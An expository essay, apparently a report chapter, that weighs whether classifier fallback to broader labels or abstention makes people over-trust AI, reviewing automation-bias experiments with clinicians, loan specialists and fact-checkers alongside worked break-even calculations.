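A user can notice an error only by knowing enough to recognize it or by finding out later. Almost anyone can tell that a dog isn't a seal, but it takes some knowledge of dogs to see that one labeled a Labrador is a golden retriever. Many of the errors that fallback removes are confusions between similar categories, so a breeder will probably notice the improvement more than a casual user will. Fallback also removes some absurd errors, such as calling a dog a seal, when the program can't decide between the two and answers "mammal" instead. It doesn't remove absurd errors that the program makes with high confidence.

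Users may also notice the vague answers more than the drop in errors. Linderman and colleagues' classifier gave exact names to fewer familiar photographs once it could fall back. The researchers also counted the steps in the tree between each answer and the truth, whether the answer was wrong or just too broad, and the average barely changed, from 0.4045 to 0.4005. To a user who minds an overly broad answer as much as a slightly wrong one, the classifier would have seemed no better than before.

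There is good evidence that users trust a machine more when they do see fewer errors. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked at slides of terrain and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present, while an automated aid gave its own answer. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids. Psychologists use the term "perfect automation schema" for this pattern of expecting a machine to be flawless and losing faith in it after seeing that it isn't. If users expect a classifier to be flawless, fallback may preserve their existing trust by hiding mistakes that would have destroyed it.

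Mistakes on easy tasks seem to damage trust the most. In two experiments published in 2006, people searched for targets with the help of an imperfect aid. The aid failed only on difficult trials for some people, and on easy trials, where they could see the mistake themselves, for others. People who had seen easy errors trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials. It made little difference whether the aid had missed a target or reported one that wasn't there.

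Critics of fallback have a similar effect in mind. If a classifier no longer calls an obvious Labrador a poodle, people should trust it more on the hard cases too. But in those experiments the extra trust was justified, because the people who had seen easy errors, and so relied on the aid less, performed worse overall.

Failures may also affect trust more than successes do. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a simulated system with an aid that identified faults, and varied how long they worked with it before it failed. Failures changed people's trust, and their tendency to follow the aid without checking, more than correct recommendations did. This matters because fallback can greatly reduce the number of failures while hardly changing the number of successes. If a classifier's errors fall from 100 in 1,000 cases to 40, its true answers rise only from 900 to 960, or less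 than 7%. A user who weighed successes and failures equally would trust it slightly more, but one who remembered mainly the failures would see them fall by more than half.

### Steady performance and vigilance

The classic evidence that people stop watching a machine comes from a flight simulation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer and manage fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's instruments for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For one group, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For the other, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the first group was catching substantially fewer of the missed malfunctions than the second.

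An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes a similar experiment with 24 adults. The high-reliability routine caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions and the low-reliability one caught 9. People whose routine alternated between the two soon detected more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while detection stayed low among those with a constant routine. When the researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still detected fewer malfunctions than the alternating group.

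The researchers had told all the participants that the routine was fallible and asked them to supervise it. A general warning that a classifier makes mistakes may therefore do little to keep its users alert. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* similarly concludes that instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

Yet the experiment doesn't support the idea that better machines make people careless. Among people with a constant routine, those whose routine caught 87.5% of malfunctions were about as vigilant as those whose routine caught 56%. Vigilance fell because the routine never changed. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of reliability, and both routines were much worse than a modern classifier with a high threshold. Still, anyone who cites this work against fallback should explain why cutting errors from 10% to 4% would make people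 less vigilant when a much larger improvement did not.

Fallback might help here, since a user who sees "Labrador", "dog" and "beagle" in turn can see that the program's performance varies. This is speculative, because the alternating routine in the simulator failed more often during every other ten-minute period and people had to deal with the extra failures, whereas a classifier that answers "dog" gives its user no comparable failure to catch.

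When watching the instruments was their only task, participants in the 1993 study caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. They may have neglected the instruments in the other condition because steering and fuel needed their attention, whatever they thought of the routine. If fallback leads to complacency, it should do so mainly among busy people, such as a technician with 400 scans to get through before lunch, rather than a forager with one mushroom and a free afternoon.

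### Bigger machines and harder falls

Some researchers argue that the more work a machine takes over, the worse people cope when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this view in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They explain that it is called the lumberjack effect because the higher trees are, the harder they fall. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which is low when a machine only gathers information, higher when it also interprets it, and higher again when it chooses or carries out an action.

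Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. It ranked the versions of the machine in each experiment by degree of automation and correlated that ranking with people's results. A correlation of 1 would mean that more automation always went with better results, and −1 that it always went with worse ones. The average correlation was 0.51 while the machine worked properly and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to take over. In the six experiments that compared machines that interpret information with machines that choose actions, the figures were 0.68 and −0.90. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured what happened after a breakdown, and 14 of the 18 used students as participants.

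Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that such results apply to skilled work. In an exchange about models of automation, they endorsed the view that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones. They then tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a realistic nuclear power simulator. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports that more automation didn't make the crews worse at handling failures, and that it improved their awareness of the situation on the study's own measure.

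Wickens and colleagues reply that the study tested the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when the automation itself fails, but here the automated system, which guided operators through test procedures, kept working while a valve in the plant got stuck. A system that helps people deal with faults could easily improve their response to a stuck valve. They add that the study didn't measure routine performance, had only eight crews in each condition, and found that operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased. These are fair objections, and they leave the question open for real workplaces, as Wickens and colleagues acknowledge.

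Even if the effect is real, it doesn't clearly count against fallback. Fallback does less of the job than a classifier that always names a breed, because a person who gets "dog" and needs the breed still has to work it out. Under the lumberjack effect, that person should be more alert. The prediction reverses for an organisation that used to pass uncertain cases to a person, since fallback now does part of that person's work. So a hospital that replaces abstention with fallback has more reason to worry about complacency than one that replaces forced guesses. It has the most reason to worry if it also lets software act on the labels, such as by booking appointments, because the software then goes from interpreting information to choosing what to do.

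### How closely reliance follows trust

The over-trust argument also assumes that people who trust a classifier more will check it less. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tracked this relationship from one decision to the next. Participants worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI, answering each one before and after seeing its advice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered science questions, and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. The AI was right about 71% of the time in the doctors' task, slightly less often than the doctors alone.

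When a person first disagreed with the AI, the researchers compared their trust rating from the previous problem with whether they then switched to the AI's answer. The correlation was between 0.80 and 0.95 across three versions of the experiment. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

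The correlations look stronger than they are because they compare average behaviour at each trust rating, which smooths out most of the variation between individual decisions. The experiment also couldn't show that trust caused the switching, since nobody can assign trust at random. A doctor who feels unsure may both give the AI a high trust rating and defer to it. Doctors' behaviour still changed a lot, and in the direction that critics of fallback expect.

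It also shows something they tend to leave out, which is that raising trust from a low level would help, because doctors with very low trust rejected two-thirds of the AI's correct advice. The harm came at the top of the trust scale. Whether fallback is dangerous therefore depends on how much its users trusted the classifier beforehand, and sceptical doctors might benefit from trusting it more.

How much people rely on a source can also differ from how much they trust it. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science as they compared explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI. The students trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them questions for fear of looking incompetent, and they used AI constantly despite distrusting it. One knew that AI made mistakes but could check it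 in private without being judged, "so I use it way more than I probably should". Another pointed out that only AI is available at two in the morning.

Eight interviews are enough to show that this happens but not how common it is, and the researchers relied on the students' own accounts of their habits. The finding is also about whether people use a machine at all, not whether they check its answers. The student who used AI too much may have checked it carefully. But if people rely on a classifier because it is convenient, its visible errors may do little to limit its use, and removing them would change little. That would weaken the over-trust argument, though over-reliance would remain a concern.

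Raees and Papangelis report that measures of trust are a poor guide to appropriate reliance. If users said in a survey that they trusted a classifier more after it adopted fallback, that would be a reason to investigate whether they had begun to miss more errors, but it wouldn't show that they had.

### How far checking can fall

Suppose a plain classifier labels 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong (all figures here are invented). Its users catch 80% of the errors and miss 20. With fallback, the classifier gets only 40 wrong, but its users have come to trust it and catch only 40% of those errors, so they miss 24. Users now miss 20% more errors, even though the classifier makes 60% fewer.

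The two systems break even if users of the second catch half of its errors, since half of 40 is 20. In general:

break-even catch rate = 1 − (errors before / errors after) × share missed before

In this example, people break even if they catch 1 − 2.5 × 0.2, or 50%, of the errors. Fallback has cut the errors by a factor of 2.5, so it leaves people worse off only if the share they miss grows by more than that factor. How much less careful they can become before this happens depends on how careful they were to begin with.

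| Errors caught before fallback | Errors missed before, out of 100 | Catch rate needed to break even with fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 87.5% |
| 80% | 20 | 50% |
| 70% | 30 | 25% |
| 60% | 40 | 0% |
| 50% | 50 | none: fallback is better even if nobody checks |

The over-trust argument is therefore strongest for users who check carefully. A team that used to catch 95% of errors will miss more errors with fallback than without it if its catch rate falls below 87.5%. A team that used to catch half would still miss fewer than before even if it stopped checking altogether.

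Srinivasan and Thomason's results with doctors suggest that a large enough drop is possible. The doctors accepted 8% of wrong diagnoses at lower trust and 26% at high trust, 3.25 times the rate. At those rates, they would accept 8 of 100 wrong diagnoses before fallback and about 10 of 40 afterwards. This assumes that fallback moves doctors all the way from lower trust to high trust, which no one has shown. The rates also cover only cases where the doctor had first disagreed with the AI. Still, they are a reason not to dismiss the 24 missed errors in the example as far-fetched.

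The catch rate can also fall without users becoming less careful. Suppose the plain classifier makes 100 errors. Of these, 60 are unsure guesses, of which users catch 54, and 40 are confident errors, of which they catch 26, for a total of 80 caught. Fallback turns the 60 guesses into true but broader answers and leaves the 40 confident errors. Users who are as careful as before will still catch 26 of those, or 65%. A manager who sees the catch rate drop from 80% to 65% may conclude that the staff have become complacent, even though they are just as careful and the number of missed errors has fallen from 20 to 14.

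These users start at 65% on the confident errors and break even at 50%, so their margin is 15 percentage points, not the 30 it first seemed.

The margin shrinks further if coarse answers also cause harm. The calculation has so far treated all 60 of them as safe. Suppose that in six of those cases someone guesses the specific diagnosis, or files "skin cancer" as a full diagnosis, and the patient suffers as much as from a wrong label. The total is then 14 plus 6, or 20, the same as with the plain classifier, so any loss of vigilance would make fallback worse.

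### When checking less is sensible

Missing 24 errors instead of 20 may be worthwhile if it saves enough checking. Suppose users pick cases to check at random and recognise every error they see. They then need 800 checks to catch 80% of errors, and 400 to catch 40%. With fallback they do 400 fewer checks and miss four more errors, so they are better off if missing an error is less bad for them than doing 100 checks.

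People may still check the wrong number of answers. With fallback, 4% of answers are wrong, so finding one error takes 25 checks on average.

| Cost of a missed error | What users should do with fallback | Users who make 400 checks, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| less than 25 checks | stop checking | better off |
| between 25 and 100 checks | check everything | better off, though they check too little |
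| more than 100 checks | check everything | worse off |

A wrong label hardly matters to someone sorting holiday photographs, so it isn't worth checking 25 pictures to find one error. For a pathologist, catching one missed tumour may justify thousands of checks. There is a range between these cases where users rely on the classifier more than an ideal user would but still benefit from fallback. Over-reliance in that range is worth fixing, but it isn't a reason to go back to a classifier that always guesses.

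These sums leave out the detail that coarse answers lose. They also treat the person who saves time as the one who is harmed by the errors, and often these are different people. A radiologist who skips a check saves a few minutes, but it is the patient who is harmed if a tumour is missed. If the clinic pays its staff per scan, they have even more reason to skip checks. Users can therefore have good reason to check less, even when this is far too little checking for everyone else.

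### The prediction that fallback lowers trust

Fallback could also lower trust. If a classifier always names a breed, users get no sign that it is ever unsure. Seeing it sometimes answer "dog" may remind them that it has limits and lead them to check its other answers more carefully. This depends on users reading a coarse label as a sign of uncertainty, and it is unclear how many do.

Explicit warnings can offset high trust. In another of their experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason waited until a participant's trust rose above 8 out of 10 and then had the AI mention why its answer might be wrong, using phrases such as "it is possible that". These participants then accepted fewer wrong answers. The warnings were less useful when the AI gave them every time.

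Fallback is poorly timed to reduce over-trust, because a classifier gives a broader answer when its own confidence is low, regardless of how much the user trusts it. The errors that matter most for over-trust are the confident ones, and on those the user sees a specific breed name with no hedge. For a broader answer to help, seeing "dog" for one photo would have to make the user doubt "Labrador" for a later one.

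Seeing a classifier give broader answers when unsure might make people trust its specific answers too much. Dzindolet and colleagues found that students kept trusting an aid that made errors if they knew why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted. Similarly, a user who sees the app answer "dog" for every blurred picture may feel that they understand its weakness, and become less careful about its answers for sharp ones.

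Other users may come to undervalue the classifier, like the owner who gets "dog" for an obvious Labrador. That answer resembles the errors on easy trials that made people ignore an aid on difficult ones. Fallback would then remove one obvious kind of failure but introduce another. The comparison is imperfect because "dog" is correct, whereas the aids in those experiments were wrong. Recent experiments on withheld and broadened advice are a better guide to how people react.

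Too little trust could easily do as much damage as too much. With fallback, 960 of the 1,000 answers in the example are true. If fallback's vagueness irritates users so much that they overrule one true answer in 40, they add 24 errors, as many as the trusting users let through.

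## Experiments in which the system withholds its answer

Abstention is the extreme case of fallback, since it gives the user no more information than an answer at the root of the hierarchy would. It removes the same uncertain guesses and leaves the same confident errors, so if removing errors makes people trust the remaining answers too much, abstention should have this effect too. Abstention also makes the classifier's uncertainty explicit, which the label "dog" does not, so if people misread even abstention, they may well misread a coarse label.

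Engineers often evaluate abstention without observing anyone using the system. They use the system's answers when it gives them, and fill in the remaining cases with recorded decisions that people made alone. This assumes that people who know the system has abstained will decide as they would have without it.

### Clinicians and the missing diagnosis

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* on 259 clinicians from nine US states, about three-quarters of them physicians. The clinicians read the records of real patients admitted to a hospital with acute respiratory failure. The usual causes are heart failure, pneumonia and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting lung condition), each of which has its own standard treatment. Some patients have more than one of these conditions, and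 some have none.

Jabbour and colleagues had 259 clinicians each treat nine patients, drawn from a set of 45. The clinicians had no AI for the first three patients. For the other six, an AI model scored the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100, and three of these six patients had at least one misleading score. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the misleading scores.

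Jabbour and colleagues identified wrong scores using diagnoses based on at least four physicians' reviews of each patient's record, whereas a real system has to estimate which of its scores are wrong. Only about one in ten of the 28 scores they withheld was right, compared with 91% of the 107 they always showed. A real confidence threshold would separate right from wrong much less well, so the experiment tested abstention under very favourable conditions.

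The table covers only the conditions with misleading scores. It shows missed treatments as a share of the treatments patients needed, and unnecessary treatments as a share of those they didn't need.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Missed treatments | Unnecessary treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Misleading scores shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Misleading scores withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

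Seeing the misleading scores led clinicians to give more unnecessary treatments and miss more necessary ones. Withholding those scores brought unnecessary treatments back to about the level without AI, but clinicians still missed as many treatments as those who saw the scores. The difference in accuracy between 55% and 62% could be due to chance, but the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues note that for these patients a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

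Every clinician did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the increase. The clinicians were also answering an online survey that took about 20 minutes, and might be more careful with a patient in front of them.

### Whether people take abstention to mean "probably nothing there"

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a deferral to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. Another explanation they offer is that the screen often still showed scores for the patient's other possible conditions, and a doctor who sees a high score for heart failure may think less about pneumonia.

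If either explanation is right, clinicians should lean towards "no" when a score is missing, and the clinicians' diagnoses fit this. Without AI, they diagnosed 28% of the conditions that patients didn't have and missed 39% of those they did have. When the AI deferred, these figures were 21% and 46%. If deferral had simply made clinicians worse at diagnosis, both kinds of error should have increased. However, neither change was statistically significant, and overall diagnostic accuracy was 62%, against 63% without AI. Withholding all three scores for a patient could help separate the two explanations, since no other diagnosis would then compete for attention.

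The researchers had tried to prevent the first misreading. Before seeing any deferrals, clinicians were given three possible meanings of a deferral and couldn't continue until they chose the correct one, that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". One of the wrong options was that the tool did not believe the patient had the condition. If misreading explains the missed treatments, some clinicians acted on the wrong meaning even after choosing the right one.

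With a real classifier, leaning towards "no" when it abstains could be the wrong response. Suppose a disease affects 5% of patients, and a well-calibrated classifier abstains whenever it puts the probability between 20% and 80%. The patients it abstains on are then at least four times as likely as the average patient to have the disease. As with the combat aid's "unknown", the right response depends on figures that the screen doesn't show.

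Experience with decision support tools may help. The 181 clinicians who had never used one in their practice missed 43% of needed treatments when the AI deferred, up from 30% without AI. The 78 who had used one missed 37% when the AI deferred and 35% without AI, and their overall accuracy was the same in both cases. But the study was too small to test this difference properly. The experienced group was also older and included more men and more physicians, so experience may not be the cause.

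### When news of a deferral helps

Telling people that a system has deferred can also improve their decisions. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Animals can be hard to spot in these photographs because they may be camouflaged, far away or partly out of the frame.

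A real classifier had deferred on all 80 photographs because its score for each fell in a range where people tended to do better. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier's prediction was right for half of them. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four messages, which differed in whether they included the classifier's prediction and whether they mentioned that the AI had deferred.

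| What the message gave | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deferral only | 61.9% |
| Deferral and prediction | about 59% |
| Neither | 58.4% |
| Prediction only | about 56% |

Bondi and colleagues report the second and fourth results only as part of averages, so the figures for those two are approximations derived from the averages. They think that telling people the system had deferred helped because people inferred that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. They didn't record how long people spent on each photograph, which would have helped to check this explanation.

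Predictions probably did harm partly because people and the classifier tended to find the same photographs difficult. When the classifier was right, about 70% of people's unaided answers already agreed with it, so its prediction had few mistakes to correct. When it was wrong, only 45% agreed, so it could mislead more people. Compared with no message, a right prediction shown alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7.

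At those rates, showing the prediction alone would help only if it were right more than 63% of the time. This classifier was right on 58% of all the photographs on which it deferred.

A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, had 108 people decide whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket. Some phrases were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". People labelled the ambiguous phrases correctly 76% of the time when a simulated system suggested the right label, 69% when it abstained and 42% when it suggested the wrong one. If people responded in the same way to a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, the suggestions would have to be right more than about 79% of the time to improve people's accuracy more than abstaining does. Yet about half of those who saw suggestions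 on the ambiguous phrases said the suggestions hadn't influenced them.

In both the hospital and the Serengeti experiments, people decided differently when they knew that the system had abstained than when they saw no such message. Records of unaided decisions therefore poorly predict how a system that abstains will perform, and can either overestimate or underestimate its performance. The Serengeti comparison is less clean, because people who saw no message for one photograph had seen the AI's messages for others. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their results to hold for every task.

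The two experiments also withheld different things. In the Serengeti, a deferral without a prediction left only the photograph on the screen, and people may have looked harder. In the hospital cases, some of the AI's scores often remained, and clinicians may have focused on those and overlooked the missing one. A coarse label is more like the hospital cases, since "skin cancer" also gives the doctor part of an answer. Bondi and colleagues report overall accuracy but not missed animals, so the Serengeti results can't show whether deferral made people more likely to answer "no animal".

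### Whether people accept more of the remaining answers

The over-trust argument is mainly about the answers a system still gives, and neither experiment shows whether people accept more wrong ones. Bondi and colleagues used only photographs on which the classifier had deferred. Jabbour and colleagues withheld nearly all the wrong scores, so clinicians had few left to accept. For the scores that the AI always showed, clinicians made the right treatment decision 76% of the time without AI, 81% when they saw every score and 83% when the AI withheld some. Withholding some scores evidently didn't discourage clinicians from using the good ones.

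*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) provides evidence that withholding advice makes people accept more of it. In the experiment, 1,096 online workers estimated the risk that defendants released before trial would break the terms of their release. Each worker assessed 50 defendants, and workers in most groups could revise their first estimate after seeing an algorithm's.

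When the algorithm's estimate differed from their own, people who always saw it adopted it 31% of the time, while people who saw it for only a random selection of defendants adopted it 68% of the time. Within the second group, those who happened to see fewer estimates adopted a larger share of them. Noti and Chen call this the scarcity effect, and suspect that people get used to constant advice and value rare advice more. They acknowledge that their design can't show what caused the large gap between the two groups.

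Both groups got advice from the same algorithm, so better advice doesn't explain the higher acceptance. Random withholding also didn't make people more accurate. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.755 with it and 0.770 with constant advice. These results aren't clear evidence of over-reliance, because most people would have done better by following the algorithm more often. It scored about 0.80, while people without advice scored 0.719. The acceptance rate also combines good and bad advice, so it doesn't show whether people became less careful about bad advice.

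Choosing the right moments to advise improved accuracy. Noti and Chen trained a program to show the algorithm's estimate only when it was likely to be better than the person's own, and people who used the program scored 0.781. Without advice, people put the risk at zero in about one case in ten, and those estimates were more accurate than their others. The algorithm never gave an estimate of zero, and people who saw its advice every time almost stopped giving one, while those who saw it selectively continued to do so.

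Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, found that the effect of withholding advice depends on how expert people think they are. Their 455 participants each made eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. The researchers told about half of them that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, then showed them "No advice available" on two questions picked at random. On the last two questions, everyone received advice that differed from their first choice.

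| | Accepted when the AI always advised | Accepted after the AI had abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as most expert | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, but the fall among the less confident people could be due to chance. The less confident people outnumbered the self-rated experts by about three to one, so the two changes cancelled out, and participants accepted about 64% of the advice overall in both conditions.

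Among the self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted advice. On questions they first got wrong, those who always received advice accepted 57% of it early on and 41% later. Those whose AI sometimes abstained accepted 61% early on and 67% later. This second group also reported less mental effort, though that accounted for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points in the table. Their confidence in the AI's recommendations didn't rise measurably, so the higher acceptance may have had little to do with trust.

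All the advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting more of it could improve people's decisions but not harm them. The results therefore don't show whether the self-rated experts, who accepted more of this advice, would also have accepted more bad advice. Their increase is a reason to test this, particularly because many classifiers are meant for professionals.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test, because its participants did see wrong answers. The study showed 599 people an AI's responses to 18 general questions. The AI refused to answer zero, two or four of the questions, and half of the answers it gave were false. People rated both the true and the false answers as no more accurate, and no more confident, when the AI refused some questions than when it refused none. Higher ratings would have suggested that people took the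 refusals as a sign that the AI knew the answers it did give.

This is some evidence against the over-trust argument, but it isn't strong. The refusals didn't make the remaining answers more reliable, since half of these were still false. If an AI abstained where it would have been wrong, people might learn that its other answers were usually right and check them less. The researchers also asked people to rate the accuracy of each answer, which may have made them more critical than usual, and nobody had to act on an answer.

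Papenmeier and colleagues also found no sign that abstention changes trust. On average, participants rated the system's trustworthiness 5.7 out of 7 when it abstained on ambiguous phrases, 5.8 when it labelled them correctly and 5.9 when it labelled them wrongly. The errors didn't reduce trust, probably because participants couldn't spot them. Abstention should have little effect on trust if users don't notice the errors it prevents.

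None of these experiments used a system that both abstained on the cases it found hard and gave confident wrong answers on other cases for people to accept or reject. A direct test would need both. Acceptance rose in one experiment and among some people in another, while ratings of accuracy and trust stayed the same in the other two. It is therefore plausible but untested that abstention makes people accept more wrong answers.

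There is better evidence that people dislike getting no answer. Nahar and colleagues' participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Giving a reason for the refusal helped when the AI refused twice but had no clear effect when it refused four times.

Professionals who used AVA, an AI system for policy and development research that can answer "I don't know", were more divided. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports that they generally preferred that answer to speculation in high-stakes work. But one said that if it kept happening, "I'm just going to go and use Google". Users who switch to a program that always answers will again get the guesses that abstention was meant to remove. A broader answer might keep these users, since it gives them at least part of what they wanted.

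## Experiments in which the system gives a broader answer

A system can give broader answers in two ways. It can make every answer broader by a fixed rule, for example by replacing each score from 0 to 100 with "high" or "low". Or it can answer precisely when it is sure and more broadly only when it isn't, as a classifier with fallback does.

When a fixed rule makes all answers equally broad, users can't tell from the level of detail how sure the system is. If the system instead gives broader answers only when it is unsure, a precise answer is a sign of confidence. The over-trust argument is mostly about how people respond to that sign, so experiments with fixed rules test it only indirectly. They can still show whether people rely on a system more or less when its answers are less detailed.

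### A yes or no in place of a score

American mortgage lenders already use rule-based software that reduces its assessment of a borrower to a category such as "Approve/Eligible" or "Refer". In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested this kind of reduction on 149 loan specialists who averaged 12 years' experience. Each specialist judged 50 real loan applications, ten in each of five conditions, and earned ten cents for every correct approval or denial. In one condition they had no AI. In another they saw an AI model's estimate of the chance that the applicant would repay on time. In the other three they learned only whether this estimate was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

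| What specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% |
| Full score | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

The message with a 50% threshold beat the full score by 4 percentage points and no AI by 6. After Dreyfuss and Hoong allowed for differences between the applications, its lead over the full score shrank to about 3 points but remained statistically significant. The full score was not clearly better than no AI. Specialists would have been right 66% of the time by approving everyone and 82% by always following the model.

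Less information led to better decisions because the specialists gave the model too little weight. In the invented example below, they average their own estimate with the model's score and approve anyone whose average is above 50%. When they see only that the score is above 50%, they assume it is 75%, the average for such applicants. The model is more accurate than the specialists, so all three applicants should get the loan.

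| Specialist's own estimate | Model's score | Decision with the full score | Decision with "above 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 55% | deny (average 45%) | approve (average 55%) |
| 35% | 95% | approve (average 65%) | approve (average 55%) |
| 20% | 95% | approve (average 57.5%) | deny (average 47.5%) |

The message leads to the right decision about the first applicant because it groups a moderate score with strong ones, but it leads to the wrong one about the third, where the specialist needed to see the 95% to change their mind. Whether it helps overall depends on how many moderate scores it makes look stronger and how many strong ones it makes look weaker. In the experiment, the gains were larger than the losses and came mainly from creditworthy applicants whom specialists would otherwise have turned down, especially when the specialists' own estimates were between 34% and 66%.

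The threshold also has to be the score at which the right decision changes. Correct approvals and correct denials earned the same bonus, so someone who knew only the score should have approved applicants at 50% or higher. With a 30% threshold, "yes" includes many applicants who should be turned down, and with a 70% threshold, "no" includes many who should be approved. With either of those thresholds, specialists did about as well as they did without AI.

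Specialists seem to have considered how broad each message was, since they approved more applicants after a "yes" at 70% than after a "yes" at 30%. Applicants who score above 70% also look better on paper, which may explain part of the difference. Dreyfuss and Hoong had also told the specialists the threshold and how often the messages were right, while someone who reads "dog" on a phone usually gets neither figure.

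The specialists in this experiment could hardly rely on the model too much. It had every detail of the application that they had, and their own estimates added nothing to its score, so their best policy was always to follow it. Anything that made them follow it more often would improve their results.

A real loan officer may have information that the model wasn't given. Suppose the score is 55%, and the applicant mentions on the phone that their employer is closing. The officer should deny the loan, and would probably do so on seeing 55%. But if the officer sees only "above 50%", the score could be 95%, so the officer may approve the loan. In July 2025 Dreyfuss and Hoong were running further experiments in which people have this sort of information.

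Unlike fallback, the message also hides the model's doubt, because scores of 51% and 99% look the same. A model that must choose between "will repay" and "won't repay" has no broader category to fall back to, so it can only abstain. The coarser answer made people follow the model more closely, which is relevant to critics of fallback. This was good for these specialists, but it would be bad for people who already followed a model too much.

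### Three levels in place of a probability

Coarse answers had no such advantage in a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). Participants decided whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could look things up online. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates.

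Each participant judged eight statements in each of several conditions. In one, they knew only that 65% of all the statements were true. In another, they saw the AI's exact probability. In a third, they saw one of three levels, 24%, 57% or 81%, each the average for a range of probabilities. The researchers showed the levels as numbers because words such as "uncertain" might have influenced people in other ways.

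| What people saw | Correct | Used outside sources | Time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall share of true statements | 68.9% | 69.4% | 48.3 seconds |
| One of three levels | 72.5% | 63.3% | 44.6 seconds |
| Exact probability | 72.3% | 63.0% | 44.6 seconds |

Chance could easily explain the small difference between the three levels and the exact probability. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of 1.4 points or more.

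Showing only three levels reduced accuracy so little because people's accuracy rose and fell with the displayed probability in nearly straight lines. Suppose people are right 74% of the time when they see 70%, and 84% of the time when they see 90%. If accuracy follows a straight line between these points, they will be right 79% of the time when they see 80%. Showing 80% for an equal mix of the two groups of statements then produces the same overall accuracy as showing the exact figures. Agarwal and colleagues applied this reasoning to an earlier round in which 1,501 people saw exact probabilities. They predicted that people shown three levels would be right 73.2% of the time, close to the 72.5% they later observed.

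The loan and fact-checking experiments probably had different results because the fact-checkers could add information of their own. In the earlier round, when the AI gave a statement a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time. A signal that made them follow the AI more closely could have kept them from using what they had found out. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a yes-or-no signal would be best for making people follow the AI, while exact probabilities are best for getting right answers. In the loan experiment these aims coincided. The participants also differed, since the fact-checkers were members of the public and not professionals.

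The fact-checkers still followed the AI too little. When shown exact probabilities, they were right slightly less often than the AI alone, which was right 73.3% of the time. In the earlier round, they would have done better by adopting the AI's answer whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%, so Agarwal and colleagues favour automating those cases.

The main cause was participants' overconfidence in their own findings, and distrust of the AI played only a small part. Of the statements that participants marked as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people would have gained 1.7 percentage points in accuracy by giving their own information the right weight, but only 0.1 by giving the AI's probability the right weight. An earlier study found the opposite in radiologists, who gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident in their own judgement.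 Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. If so, professionals have more to gain from a change that makes a classifier seem more trustworthy.

### Less effort where the AI is confident

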